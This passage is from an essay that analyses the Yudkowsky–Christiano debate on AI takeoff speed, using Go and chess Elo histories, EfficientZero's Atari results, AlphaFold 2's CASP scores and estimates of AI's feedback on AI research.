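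These figures support Christiano's view of the order of events. AI took over parts of AI research while people still ran the laboratories, and AI systems that were mediocre researchers were widely used before anyone had a great one. Yudkowsky's view allowed for this, but these companies don't match his picture of a prototype whose predecessors had been useless for research. The speed supports Christiano's side less. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is continuous, but it leaves a government or a safety team very little time at each level.

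None of these figures measures Christiano's milestone, which was the whole field moving twice as fast. A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI to save money or to let its staff try more ideas, without getting its next model any sooner. Indices of general capability are better for detecting a change of pace, though they can't separate the effect of AI's help from that of more chips and money.

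Economists have begun to estimate the feedback directly. In July 2026, METR (2026), an organization that assesses the risks of frontier AI, published a note by two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They had found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Some mean any feedback from AI's abilities to its further improvement, which already exists. Others mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or improvement with no humans involved. The economists stopped using the term in a technical sense and asked whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", which is close to asking whether *k* is above 1.

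The paper broke the feedback into separate links and tried to estimate each one numerically. The most uncertain link was how much an increase in a model's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The estimates were a first draft, described in the paper as "very loose". It also called for the laboratories to release more data and listed what would help.

The note in METR's series describes several ways an acceleration could start and then fizzle out. Researchers might run short of data, computing power for training or running models, or the capacity to do experiments. AI might also become better at research on algorithms, or at research and development generally, without becoming much better at other things. The note concludes that the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

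Early data may not settle the matter either, because research will have doubled in pace when *k* reaches 0.5, whether *k* later stops at 0.9 or passes 1. If it stops at 0.9, research will level off at ten times the human rate.

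## Were AlphaGo, AlphaZero and EfficientZero breaks in the trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano kept returning to board games for a case they could measure, because programs that play them have had ratings for decades. Nobody has a similarly long record of how fast AI research moves. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo had contained very little that was new in AI but still "broke trends on Go performance". Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the break. He said Yudkowsky didn't really understand what had happened with deep learning in board games, but admitted that he didn't know much of the detail himself.

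### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. The figures for chess are about 35 and 80. No computer can try every line of play in either game, but Go has far more of them. The best Go programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many imaginary games from the current position, using quick and partly random moves. It tracks how often each move leads to a win and plays out more games from the moves that win more often. This method brought programs up to the level of strong amateurs.

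Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, kept the search and added neural networks, which they trained in three stages:

1. A *policy network* learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. It guessed the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and shifted towards the moves that won. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
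3. The improved copy played some 30 million more games against itself. A *value network* studied one position from each game and learned to predict the winner.

During a match, the policy network steers the search towards plausible moves. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages two estimates of who is winning, one from the value network and one from a single fast playout. After repeating this process many times, it plays the move it has explored most often. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it chose and judged them better.

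AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, needed no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with only the rules and a network with random settings. A single network now suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search guided by the network usually found better moves than the network alone, so the researchers trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who won each game. Each improvement in the network then made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

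AlphaZero followed in December and used almost the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was slightly stronger at Go than AlphaGo Zero, although it didn't use the symmetries of the Go board. In the 2021 chats, the speakers often used "AlphaZero" for either program.

### How many years early?

Players and programs earn an Elo rating from their results against one another. A 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead means about 91%. DeepMind ran two internal tournaments in which most programs had about five seconds per move. The hardware includes ordinary processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs.

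| Program | Date | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | Tested in 2015 | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Fuego | Tested in 2015 | 16 CPUs | 1,148 |
| Pachi | Tested in 2015 | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Zen | Tested in 2015 | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | Tested in 2015 | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | October 2015 | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Fan, many machines | October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
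| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals and, according to DeepMind (2017), also beat Ke Jie, the world number one. The last three ratings come from the second tournament, which put AlphaGo Fan at 3,144, so the two scales agree closely.

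Converting these ratings into years of progress requires knowing how fast Go programs had been improving before. Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that they had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is roughly one amateur rank, or about 230 Elo points on DeepMind's scale. Christiano relied on this survey and guessed that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year.

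At that rate, AlphaGo on one machine was almost five years ahead of Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo Fan was six years ahead. Two years later AlphaGo Zero was 3,256 points above Crazy Stone, or about 16 years of progress, so it arrived about 14 years early.

Christiano's own estimate of the jump rose over time. On 14 September he called it "more like a few years". A week later he began with five or six years, then recalculated with Elo. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant that 16 years of progress had taken five years and the program was 11 years early. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate differences between very strong programs. That left seven to nine years, but he later settled on ten as his best guess and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

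Christiano's figure of ten years is also AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, so by his own estimate AlphaGo Zero just qualifies. His figure before deductions differs from the 14 years above only because he started from 2012. Programs had already come close to Crazy Stone's level by then, and the old trend would have carried them further by 2015.

The old rate is uncertain too. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, warns that its graph mixes programs on 2-core laptops with AlphaGo on 1,202 CPUs and takes human ratings from several systems. AlphaGo Zero was about 11 years early if programs had been gaining 250 points a year, and almost 20 years early if they had been gaining 150.

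When Christiano first gave his answer in stones, Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a measure that made the result look predictable. He thought Elo was the obvious choice. Christiano explained that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and the change of unit made the jump look larger.

Both men doubted Elo ratings far above human level, and AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee shows why. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher, which predicts about one loss in 4,000 games. A lead of only 800 points predicts one loss in 100 games, but would still produce a 100–0 result more than a third of the time. The result fits either lead, and the gap between them is more than three years of progress at the old rate. AlphaGo Zero's rating lead over Master is easier to check. It predicts about 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

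The 2016 paper says that people had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. Christiano dismissed this as DeepMind's marketing department finding an expert with a really bad forecast. But the forecast wasn't so far from the trend. Programs gaining 200 points a year from Crazy Stone's 2015 rating would have needed about five years to reach Fan Hui's level and nearly nine to reach the best human's. DeepMind's programs beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol within six months of each other. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human.

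### Chips, people and ideas

Christiano attributed the jump to a change in who was working on Go. One programmer did most of the work on Zen, whereas the AlphaGo paper has twenty authors and the project used Google's computers. He thought the best way to predict AlphaGo Zero would have been to estimate how progress in Go depended on spending, then apply that estimate to a large laboratory's spending. He expected most reasonable formulas to give roughly the right answer.

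A crude version of the calculation roughly matches the result. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that twenty people achieve only as much as 4.5 working separately (about the square root of twenty), a field that had been gaining 200 points a year would gain about 900. DeepMind's programs gained 2,045 points between October 2015 and October 2017, or about 1,000 a year. But without any duplication, the same calculation would predict 4,000 points a year. Nobody had chosen a formula before seeing the result, so the fit shows only that spending *could* explain the jump.

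DeepMind also had far more computing power for training. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move in its practice games. If those games averaged 200 moves, one machine playing them one after another would have taken about 12 years to finish the first 4.9 million. DeepMind finished them in three days. Few people writing Go programs in their spare time could have tried the same method, even if they had thought of it.

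The effect of computing power during a match is easier to study, because Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on different numbers of chips. It scored 2,181 with one GPU, 2,738 with two, and 2,890 with eight. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, along with many more CPUs, added only another 250 points, or about 55 for each doubling of GPUs.

The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on the hardware it ran on. With one GPU, it was little more than a year ahead of Crazy Stone, and with 176 it was six years ahead. The one-GPU figure probably understates AlphaGo's strength slightly, since DeepMind kept the other settings it used for a larger machine and gave the program only two seconds a move. Still, someone who had seen AlphaGo only on cheap hardware would have thought it a good new program but not a historic one.

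AlphaGo Zero decisively beat an earlier version of AlphaGo while using 4 TPUs to its 48, so more chips don't explain the improvement. Silver and colleagues looked for the cause by training four networks on the same games. Replacing the old network design with a residual network, a design borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these two changes were worth around six years of progress at the old rate.

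Two fairly simple ideas did more than a large increase in hardware, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But one of them came from image recognition, which had many more researchers than Go did. A small field can jump when someone brings in ideas from a larger one. If general AI is the largest and richest field by the time it matters, as Christiano expected, there will be no larger field to take ideas from.

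The 2016 paper also reports tests of AlphaGo with parts missing, which bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a precursor can have most of the technology without most of the effect. Without its value network, AlphaGo was rated 2,416 and won about 5% of its games against the complete version. But it was still almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone, and would have been the best Go program in the world if it had been released a year earlier.

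Whether there was a jump at all depends on the graph's horizontal axis. Go ratings turn sharply upwards in 2015 when plotted against calendar years, but AlphaGo Zero's rating rises smoothly from random play when plotted against hours of training, and passes AlphaGo Lee's after 36 hours. Yudkowsky could reply that the second graph would not have helped a forecaster in 2014, because nobody had yet trained a Go program this way and there was no earlier curve to extend.

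### What did neural networks do to chess?

On 20 September, Christiano suggested chess as a test. He asked whether Yudkowsky had a mental picture of chess strength over time, and whether it jumped noticeably when neural networks arrived. If AlphaGo's lead was large because Go had been neglected, the jump in chess should be smaller, because many skilled people had been improving chess programs for decades.

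Yudkowsky guessed that the curve of chess ratings would rise a bit faster for Deep Blue, level off, and then jump for DeepMind's programs. He said he didn't have strong opinions about it, and that DeepMind had wanted a simpler and more general program, not the strongest possible chess player. Christiano posted a list of the best chess ratings by year, but its last entry covered only an early neural evaluation, and he said he didn't know the full effect of neural evaluation.

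In its first published match, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program. According to *truth from zero*, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Grace's 2013 survey had found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, so AlphaZero was about two years ahead of the trend. Much the same method had put DeepMind more than a decade ahead in Go.

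Two years may be an overestimate. Critics complained that DeepMind had run Stockfish with poor settings. In a later match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, which put it only about 50 Elo points ahead.

Neural networks then spread to other chess programs. Volunteers copied DeepMind's method in an open program called Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in a major computer championship in 2019. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions and measured a gain of roughly 90 points, again about two years of progress.

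So neural networks did make a noticeable step in chess, as Yudkowsky guessed, but a small one, as Christiano's view implies. Comparing chess with shogi also supports Christiano's claim that jumps are larger where fewer people have been working. Fewer programmers had worked on shogi than on chess, and *Learning to Play* reports that AlphaZero's lead was larger in shogi.

Draws weaken the comparison, however. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, and even a program that never loses can gain very little rating from opponents it nearly always draws with. Go games rarely end in a draw, so a better program can keep winning. Some of the difference between two years and fourteen is probably due to draws rather than to how crowded the fields were.

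AlphaZero's chess would look like a much more sudden break, and an enormous one, on a graph of playing strength per position examined. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, or almost 900 times fewer. Chess players don't care about this measure, but someone looking for signs of deeper thinking might. Yudkowsky's remark about generality also concerns something a chess rating doesn't measure. Before AlphaZero, no single design had beaten the best specialized programs at chess, shogi and Go.

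### EfficientZero and the missing baseline

On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up a new program, EfficientZero, which an academic group had made by modifying DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. It had reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play, because it sees only every fourth frame. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He thought this was the most AGI-like area of current research and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

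EfficientZero's improvement was hard to judge. Rohin Shah noted that it had 2.7 times the average score and 2.8 times the median score of the best earlier system. He thought this was a big deal but not a crazy one. Yudkowsky replied that they couldn't judge how far ahead it was from game scores, and he wanted to know how many frames the earlier systems would have needed to play equally well. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit.

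The size of the improvement depends on which earlier system EfficientZero is compared with. DeepMind had trained one version of MuZero on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many as EfficientZero used. The original version, which didn't reuse its past experience, had needed 20 billion, or 200,000 times as many. Neither ratio is a fair comparison, since MuZero seemed to have used its extra frames to play better than EfficientZero. Yudkowsky himself passed on a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, that the more efficient version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames to match EfficientZero.

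A fourfold gain looked much less like a refutation. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold improvement was "not mindblowing". Those guesses imply that efficiency had been rising by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A fourfold gain would then be about 16 months of progress, and EfficientZero arrived only about four months early. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger than fourfold. If it was tenfold, EfficientZero was a little over a year early, which would be surprising but far less so than AlphaGo Zero.

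MuZero may also have been the wrong system to compare EfficientZero with. Christiano found that SPR, a program from a small academic group, had held the record for learning from so few frames since late 2020. SPR learned by predicting how its own internal picture of the game would change, which gave it far more to learn from than the score alone. MuZero was worse at this kind of prediction but could search ahead, like AlphaGo. EfficientZero combined SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's search. Christiano thought an academic who knew the field would have predicted a large gain from this, and would have said that nobody had done it because MuZero was hard to reproduce.

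Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher in the discussion, couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't tried the improved prediction. It seemed "super obvious" to her, and she remembered people talking about it in about 2018. Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was only speculating, wondered whether it made the program worse at board games. Christiano said that if DeepMind had tried as hard as the academics and failed, he would have given the academics only a 10–20% chance of succeeding, but that their success was not very surprising if DeepMind had hardly tried.

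Ngo objected that if DeepMind thought learning games quickly was part of the path to AGI, its failure to work on the problem was also evidence against Christiano, who expected companies to invest in whatever mattered. Christiano doubted that learning games quickly did matter. He thought that learning an Atari game in two hours mostly meant learning to see what was on the screen, and that it had little to do with how people learn such games or with anything that would make money.

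Measuring in frames also favours EfficientZero, because a program that searches ahead can learn from fewer frames by using more computation on each one. Christiano expected the combination to need fewer frames but more computing power. That is worthwhile for a robot that learns slowly from real experience, but not for a video game that a computer can replay millions of times.

By the next day they were mostly arguing about whether Atari could test Christiano's view at all. Yudkowsky asked whether that view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research, where companies were already making money. Christiano agreed that something like this was essential to it. He ranked EfficientZero as the most neglected work, followed by the language models of 2016 and then the computer vision of 2021, and he expected transformative AI to come from an area far less neglected than any of these. He said he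 would be really surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be what was needed to make useful robots, because much larger and better-funded teams were working on robotics.

Yudkowsky replied that if a jump in a neglected field doesn't count against Christiano, smooth progress in such fields shouldn't count much in his favour. Yudkowsky had earlier posted a graph of AI records that seemed to favour Christiano because most of them had improved gradually, but hardly any were for profitable tasks. Christiano answered that most things improve gradually when many people work on them, whether or not they make money. He accepted that something from "out of left field" could beat the well-funded teams, but said he would bet against it every time.

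## Was AlphaFold 2 a sudden jump, and in what?

Hardly anyone needed a better Go program, but biologists had wanted a quick way to find the shapes of proteins for about fifty years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene. Finding the shape by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. When Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi reviewed the field in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), the public archive held only about 175,000 structures.

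For most proteins the sequence determines the shape, so a computer should in principle be able to calculate the shape from the sequence, though not by trying every possibility. A chain of 100 amino acids would take about 10<sup>52</sup> years to find its shape by random search, yet most simple proteins fold within seconds. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating the folding. Yudkowsky cited it as a jump that had shocked a whole field of specialists. Christiano doubted that it was worth much, which could be true even if Yudkowsky was right.

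The evidence for AlphaFold 2 is better than the evidence for Go, where the ratings came from DeepMind's own tournaments. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction programs every two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues describe how it works in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021). The organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

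The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and measure the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. If 60% are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 92% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83. Random guesses get about 20, a prediction with roughly the right fold gets about 50, and one with the small details right gets more than 90. Because experiments contain errors, the CASP organizers treat anything above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

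### How early was it?

The hardest targets are proteins that don't detectably resemble any known structure. On these, the best median score was about 40 in 2016, according to Bouatta and colleagues. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 to 87 in 2020. Across all targets, the median rose from 68.5 with the first AlphaFold to 92.4 with AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 2 improved much less on easy proteins, because earlier programs could already copy the structure of a known relative. The trend lines for earlier rounds start at about 90 for the easiest targets and fall steeply as the targets get harder. The 2020 line starts at about 95 and falls only to about 85. So the jump was mostly in the range of proteins that a computer could predict well.

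To convert the gain on the hardest targets into years, we again need an earlier rate, and there are at least three candidates. *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions* mentions a score of about 35 in 2006, which is so low that it must refer to hard targets. If so, the field gained only about 5 points in the following decade. Deep learning then sped everyone up. The protein specialist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, his review of the 2018 round, that the second-best group had improved by one normal round's worth of progress and that AlphaFold had added another. If those two steps were equal, each was worth about 9.5 points, or 4.7 points a year.

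| Earlier rate | Points a year | Time needed for the gain of 2018–2020 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score, 2006–2016 | 0.5 | 56 years | 54 |
| The field without DeepMind, 2016–2018 | 4.7 | 6 years | 4 |
| Best score including DeepMind, 2016–2018 | 9.5 | 3 years | 1 |

The middle row seems the fairest to me. The first leaves out the arrival of deep learning, which everyone in the field had noticed by 2018, and the last includes DeepMind's previous jump in the trend. AlQuraishi warned readers to take his estimate of normal progress with a "mountainful of salt", since it rested on a few recent rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies.

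His own expectations suggest a somewhat larger jump. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalled an unpublished forecast from 2018 that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. By that forecast, AlphaFold 2 came about eight years early. He had also expected the typical error to fall to 4 ångströms by 2022, and he thought the second-best group of 2020 was roughly on course for that, but AlphaFold 2 had already reached 1.6. A jump of four to eight years is smaller than AlphaGo Zero's lead and AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though measured against the slow rate of progress in 2006–2016, the jump would be far above that threshold.

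There was little room for another jump on this measure. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the best scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. They think most predictions are now as close to the experimental structures as the experiments' own errors allow.

### Old parts and new parts

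Programs before AlphaFold 2, including the first AlphaFold, worked in several separate steps. They collected the sequences of related proteins from many species and looked for positions that tended to change together. Two such positions are probably close in the folded protein, since a change in one often needs a matching change in its neighbour. A neural network turned these statistics into estimated distances between amino acids. The estimates could be inconsistent, so a separate program, often based on physics, looked for the shape that fitted them best.

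AlphaFold 2 takes the related sequences as input instead of a statistical summary of them. It uses attention, a mechanism by which a network learns which parts of its input should affect which others. One module makes an initial estimate of the distances between amino acids, then repeatedly uses that estimate to reanalyze the sequences and improve it. A second module turns the result into a three-dimensional structure and refines it. DeepMind trained the two modules together, so that errors in the final structure could be used to adjust every earlier step.

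Much of this had precedents. Attention came from machine translation. AlQuraishi and a group led by John Ingraham had each built a program that could be trained end to end, although neither could compete with the best conventional programs. Jinbo Xu had shown in 2016 that deep learning could substantially improve protein prediction. AlQuraishi thought that reading the raw sequences repeatedly was new, but it too had simpler forerunners.

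This fits Yudkowsky's description well. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he called AlphaFold 2 a combination of many "secret sauces" with scattered precedents, and said it had shocked specialists "even after the previous shock of AlphaFold". Specialists were indeed shocked. AlQuraishi wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance so rapid. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were among the assessors, called it "astonishing" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. The organizers also had to give up their belief that only methods based on physics could get the atomic details right, which had led them in 2008 to add a category for refining rough predictions. AlphaFold 2 got those details right without a separate refinement stage of that kind.

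Tracking progress on the ingredients of structure prediction would not have helped them foresee AlphaFold 2 either. One ingredient was predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best entrant's precision at this rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, but only to 75.1% in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 appeared.

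Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to a large laboratory entering a small field, but that explanation works less well for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had already entered the field by 2018, and its first program was only about one round ahead. The bigger jump came on its second attempt, so the arrival of a rich newcomer doesn't explain it, though more spending may explain part of it. The field also had many competitors, with 97 groups from 19 countries taking part in the 2020 round. Christiano later counted AlphaFold among the advances in crowded fields that were evidence against his view, and I think he was right to.

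Yudkowsky's stronger claim was that "Deepmind alone" knew how to combine such pieces, which was true for only a short time. Other groups had needed two years to overtake the first AlphaFold, and by 2020 some public prediction servers were about as good as it had been. In June 2021, about seven months after AlphaFold 2 appeared, David Baker's group at the University of Washington released a draft paper on RoseTTAFold, a program whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. DeepMind did not publish its full method and code until July. Baker's group had only DeepMind's general ideas to work from, because DeepMind had given a conference talk that AlQuraishi thought "barely resembled a methods talk".

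They also knew that the problem was solvable, which nobody had known before. AlQuraishi thought this meant the remaining work was mostly engineering. Following DeepMind therefore took much less skill than going first, but RoseTTAFold still didn't match AlphaFold 2. By 2024 most successful CASP entrants built on some version of AlphaFold. One academic server did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's newer program, but it used AlphaFold's methods.

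A seven-month lead would be short for a commercial product but very long if the leading system could improve itself in weeks. The speed of imitation is therefore reassuring only to people who already expect a slow takeoff.

### From accuracy to use

Yudkowsky observed that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, while the first AlphaFold was not. The first AlphaFold's median score on the hardest targets was about two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's, but it was less than two-thirds as useful to a biologist who needs to know where individual atoms are, because they can't get that from a structure with only roughly the right fold.

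Biologists started using AlphaFold 2's predictions almost at once. X-ray experiments often produce data that researchers can't interpret without a good first guess at the structure. By the time the CASP organizers wrote up the 2020 round, researchers had already used AlphaFold 2's predictions to solve some difficult cases. In July 2022, DeepMind released more than 200 million predictions, covering nearly all catalogued proteins, according to *AlphaFold* (2020). That was over a thousand times the number of structures that experiments had produced in half a century.

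That ratio exaggerates the change in what biologists could do. Many of the predictions are for closely related proteins or are unreliable in places, and older programs had already produced usable models of proteins with known relatives. Still, AlphaFold 2 spread quickly by scientific standards. In announcing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said that more than two million people had used it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the prize for the program, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. The prize came less than four years after the contest, while Nobel Prizes often come decades after the work.

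Scientists could adopt AlphaFold 2 this quickly because the program was free and nobody needed a licence to look up a protein. The institutional delays that Yudkowsky expected to hold AI back were absent, so people adopted a much better tool about as fast as they could learn to use it.

### What has it been worth?

In a logged discussion on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether AlphaFold 2 already counted as a prototype that had jumped to giant impact, or whether he would say it didn't because it hadn't doubled GDP. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, but guessed that its value was "pretty small". If so, it didn't challenge his view, because he would have been surprised only if it were worth far more than the research cost.

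New drugs are the most likely source of large economic value, because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. A good structure gives only limited help in finding compounds that attach. *Benchmarking AlphaFold-enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery* (Wong et al., 2022) used AlphaFold 2's structures to predict which antibacterial compounds would attach to which bacterial proteins. In laboratory tests of 12 of the proteins, the predictions were no better than chance. Predictions from experimental structures were about as bad, so the weak point was the software that matched compounds to proteins.

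Lyu and colleagues (2024) had more success in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery*. They searched large libraries for molecules that would attach to either of two human receptors, then tested hundreds of candidates. AlphaFold 2's structures led them to active molecules about as often as experimental structures did. For these receptors, a free prediction could replace an expensive experiment but not improve on its results.

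Newer programs predict the attached molecule as well. For the 2024 round of CASP, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached. AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat all the entrants. But the predictions were often less accurate than experiments, even though Kryshtafovych and colleagues considered the set relatively easy.

Even with a perfect protein structure, most of the work of making a drug would remain. A new drug usually takes more than ten years to reach patients, and most candidates fail in human trials, often because they are unsafe or because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help. A project that began when DeepMind released its code would normally finish in the 2030s. The evidence to 2026 therefore can't show how much AlphaFold will eventually contribute to medicine, but it rules out a sudden economic effect in the first five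 years.

Drug companies have paid for the technology on similar assumptions. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company had set up to turn this research into drugs, announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The two drug companies would pay $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects met their goals. Less than 3% of the possible total was guaranteed, and the companies were paying for access to much more than AlphaFold 2.

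Income is a poor measure of a free program's value, however. Yudkowsky had warned in the same conversation, while discussing Codex, that a technology's earnings may be much smaller than its benefits. Another approach is to count the experiments the program replaces, at a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 each. Multiplying that by all 200 million predictions gives an absurd $20 trillion, since nobody would have paid to determine most of those structures. But suppose the program cost $100 million to develop and has saved biologists 10,000 experiments. It would then have been worth $1 billion, or ten times its cost, which Christiano had said would not surprise him in a case picked for its success. If it had saved 100,000 experiments, it would start to count against his view. But there is no sign of the $100 billion a year from nowhere that he thought Yudkowsky's view should predict.

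So AlphaFold 2 doesn't break Christiano's rule about value, although it counts against his expectation that crowded fields move in small steps. Yudkowsky's argument required only a jump in ability, because he expected institutions to hold back the economic effect until an AI could act without them. AlphaFold 2 made that jump without anything like a core of generality. In the 2022 and 2024 rounds, entrants tried deep learning on RNA, another chain molecule that folds. Their programs did no better than traditional methods, and the organizers think this is mainly because far fewer RNA structures are available for training. By Yudkowsky's own standard, AlphaFold 2's cognition is shallow, so a system can shock the experts in its field without being able to solve problems outside it.

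## Why did the two views yield so few early tests?

AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had all appeared before Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about them, and the two had not both written forecasts that could be compared. Yudkowsky still counted all three as evidence for his view. In his comments on "Takeoff Speeds", he wrote that the people it persuaded were the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then caught "flatfooted" by these programs. Christiano objected in the log of their discussion that anyone who says this needs to have made some prediction of their own. He thought Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been much more wrong than right. He could accept that they disagreed about nothing observable before AGI, but in that case he didn't think Yudkowsky should claim credit for great predictions.

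Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about GPT-3 again in the comments under the log. Christiano wrote that it was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised in retrospect wasn't enough. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had predicted it, and wanted Christiano to put his forecasts on record too. That standard is fair, but under it Yudkowsky couldn't claim to have predicted GPT-3 either.

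Yudkowsky distrusted smooth histories of both AI and flight because, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, people know in hindsight which measure to graph. Christiano replied that the candidate measures already exist. He argued that a gradualist should give each of them a better chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky does, so Yudkowsky could name some and they could bet.

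Christiano also didn't trust himself to work out after the fact what Yudkowsky's view would have implied. He said he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky, such as papers reporting surprisingly large gains and laboratories failing to invest in larger models, though he thought he saw more evidence on the other side.

### Two claims to the same trend

Yudkowsky thought the basic problem was that the two stories differed mainly in how they ended. For the next few years, he and Christiano would both forecast by extending current trends.

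Ajeya Cotra tried to find a bet anyway. In the September log of Christiano and colleagues, she suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected this to fail. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to get from human to superhuman performance, Christiano happily betting that this would continue, and himself having to protest, "No that is MY trend".

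He also thought benchmarks were especially likely to stay on trend, because researchers work to raise the scores even when the scores no longer reflect the underlying ability. People's own impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to distort, but they would also be much harder to bet on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were both willing to consult superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Christiano was happy to bet against them on machine learning but didn't know whether they had published any forecasts about it, so Carl Shulman pointed him to an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Yudkowsky said he would give Christiano credit for beating the superforecasters, but would bet against him only if the two of them disagreed with the superforecasters in different directions.

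Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano each look at a measure's values for only two years, say 2010 and 2011, and predict the rest. They would then have to rely on their theories of progress instead of on the trend that both accepted. He said this would work only if they knew very little about the field already, and Christiano didn't take up the idea.

### What is a run of boring outcomes worth?

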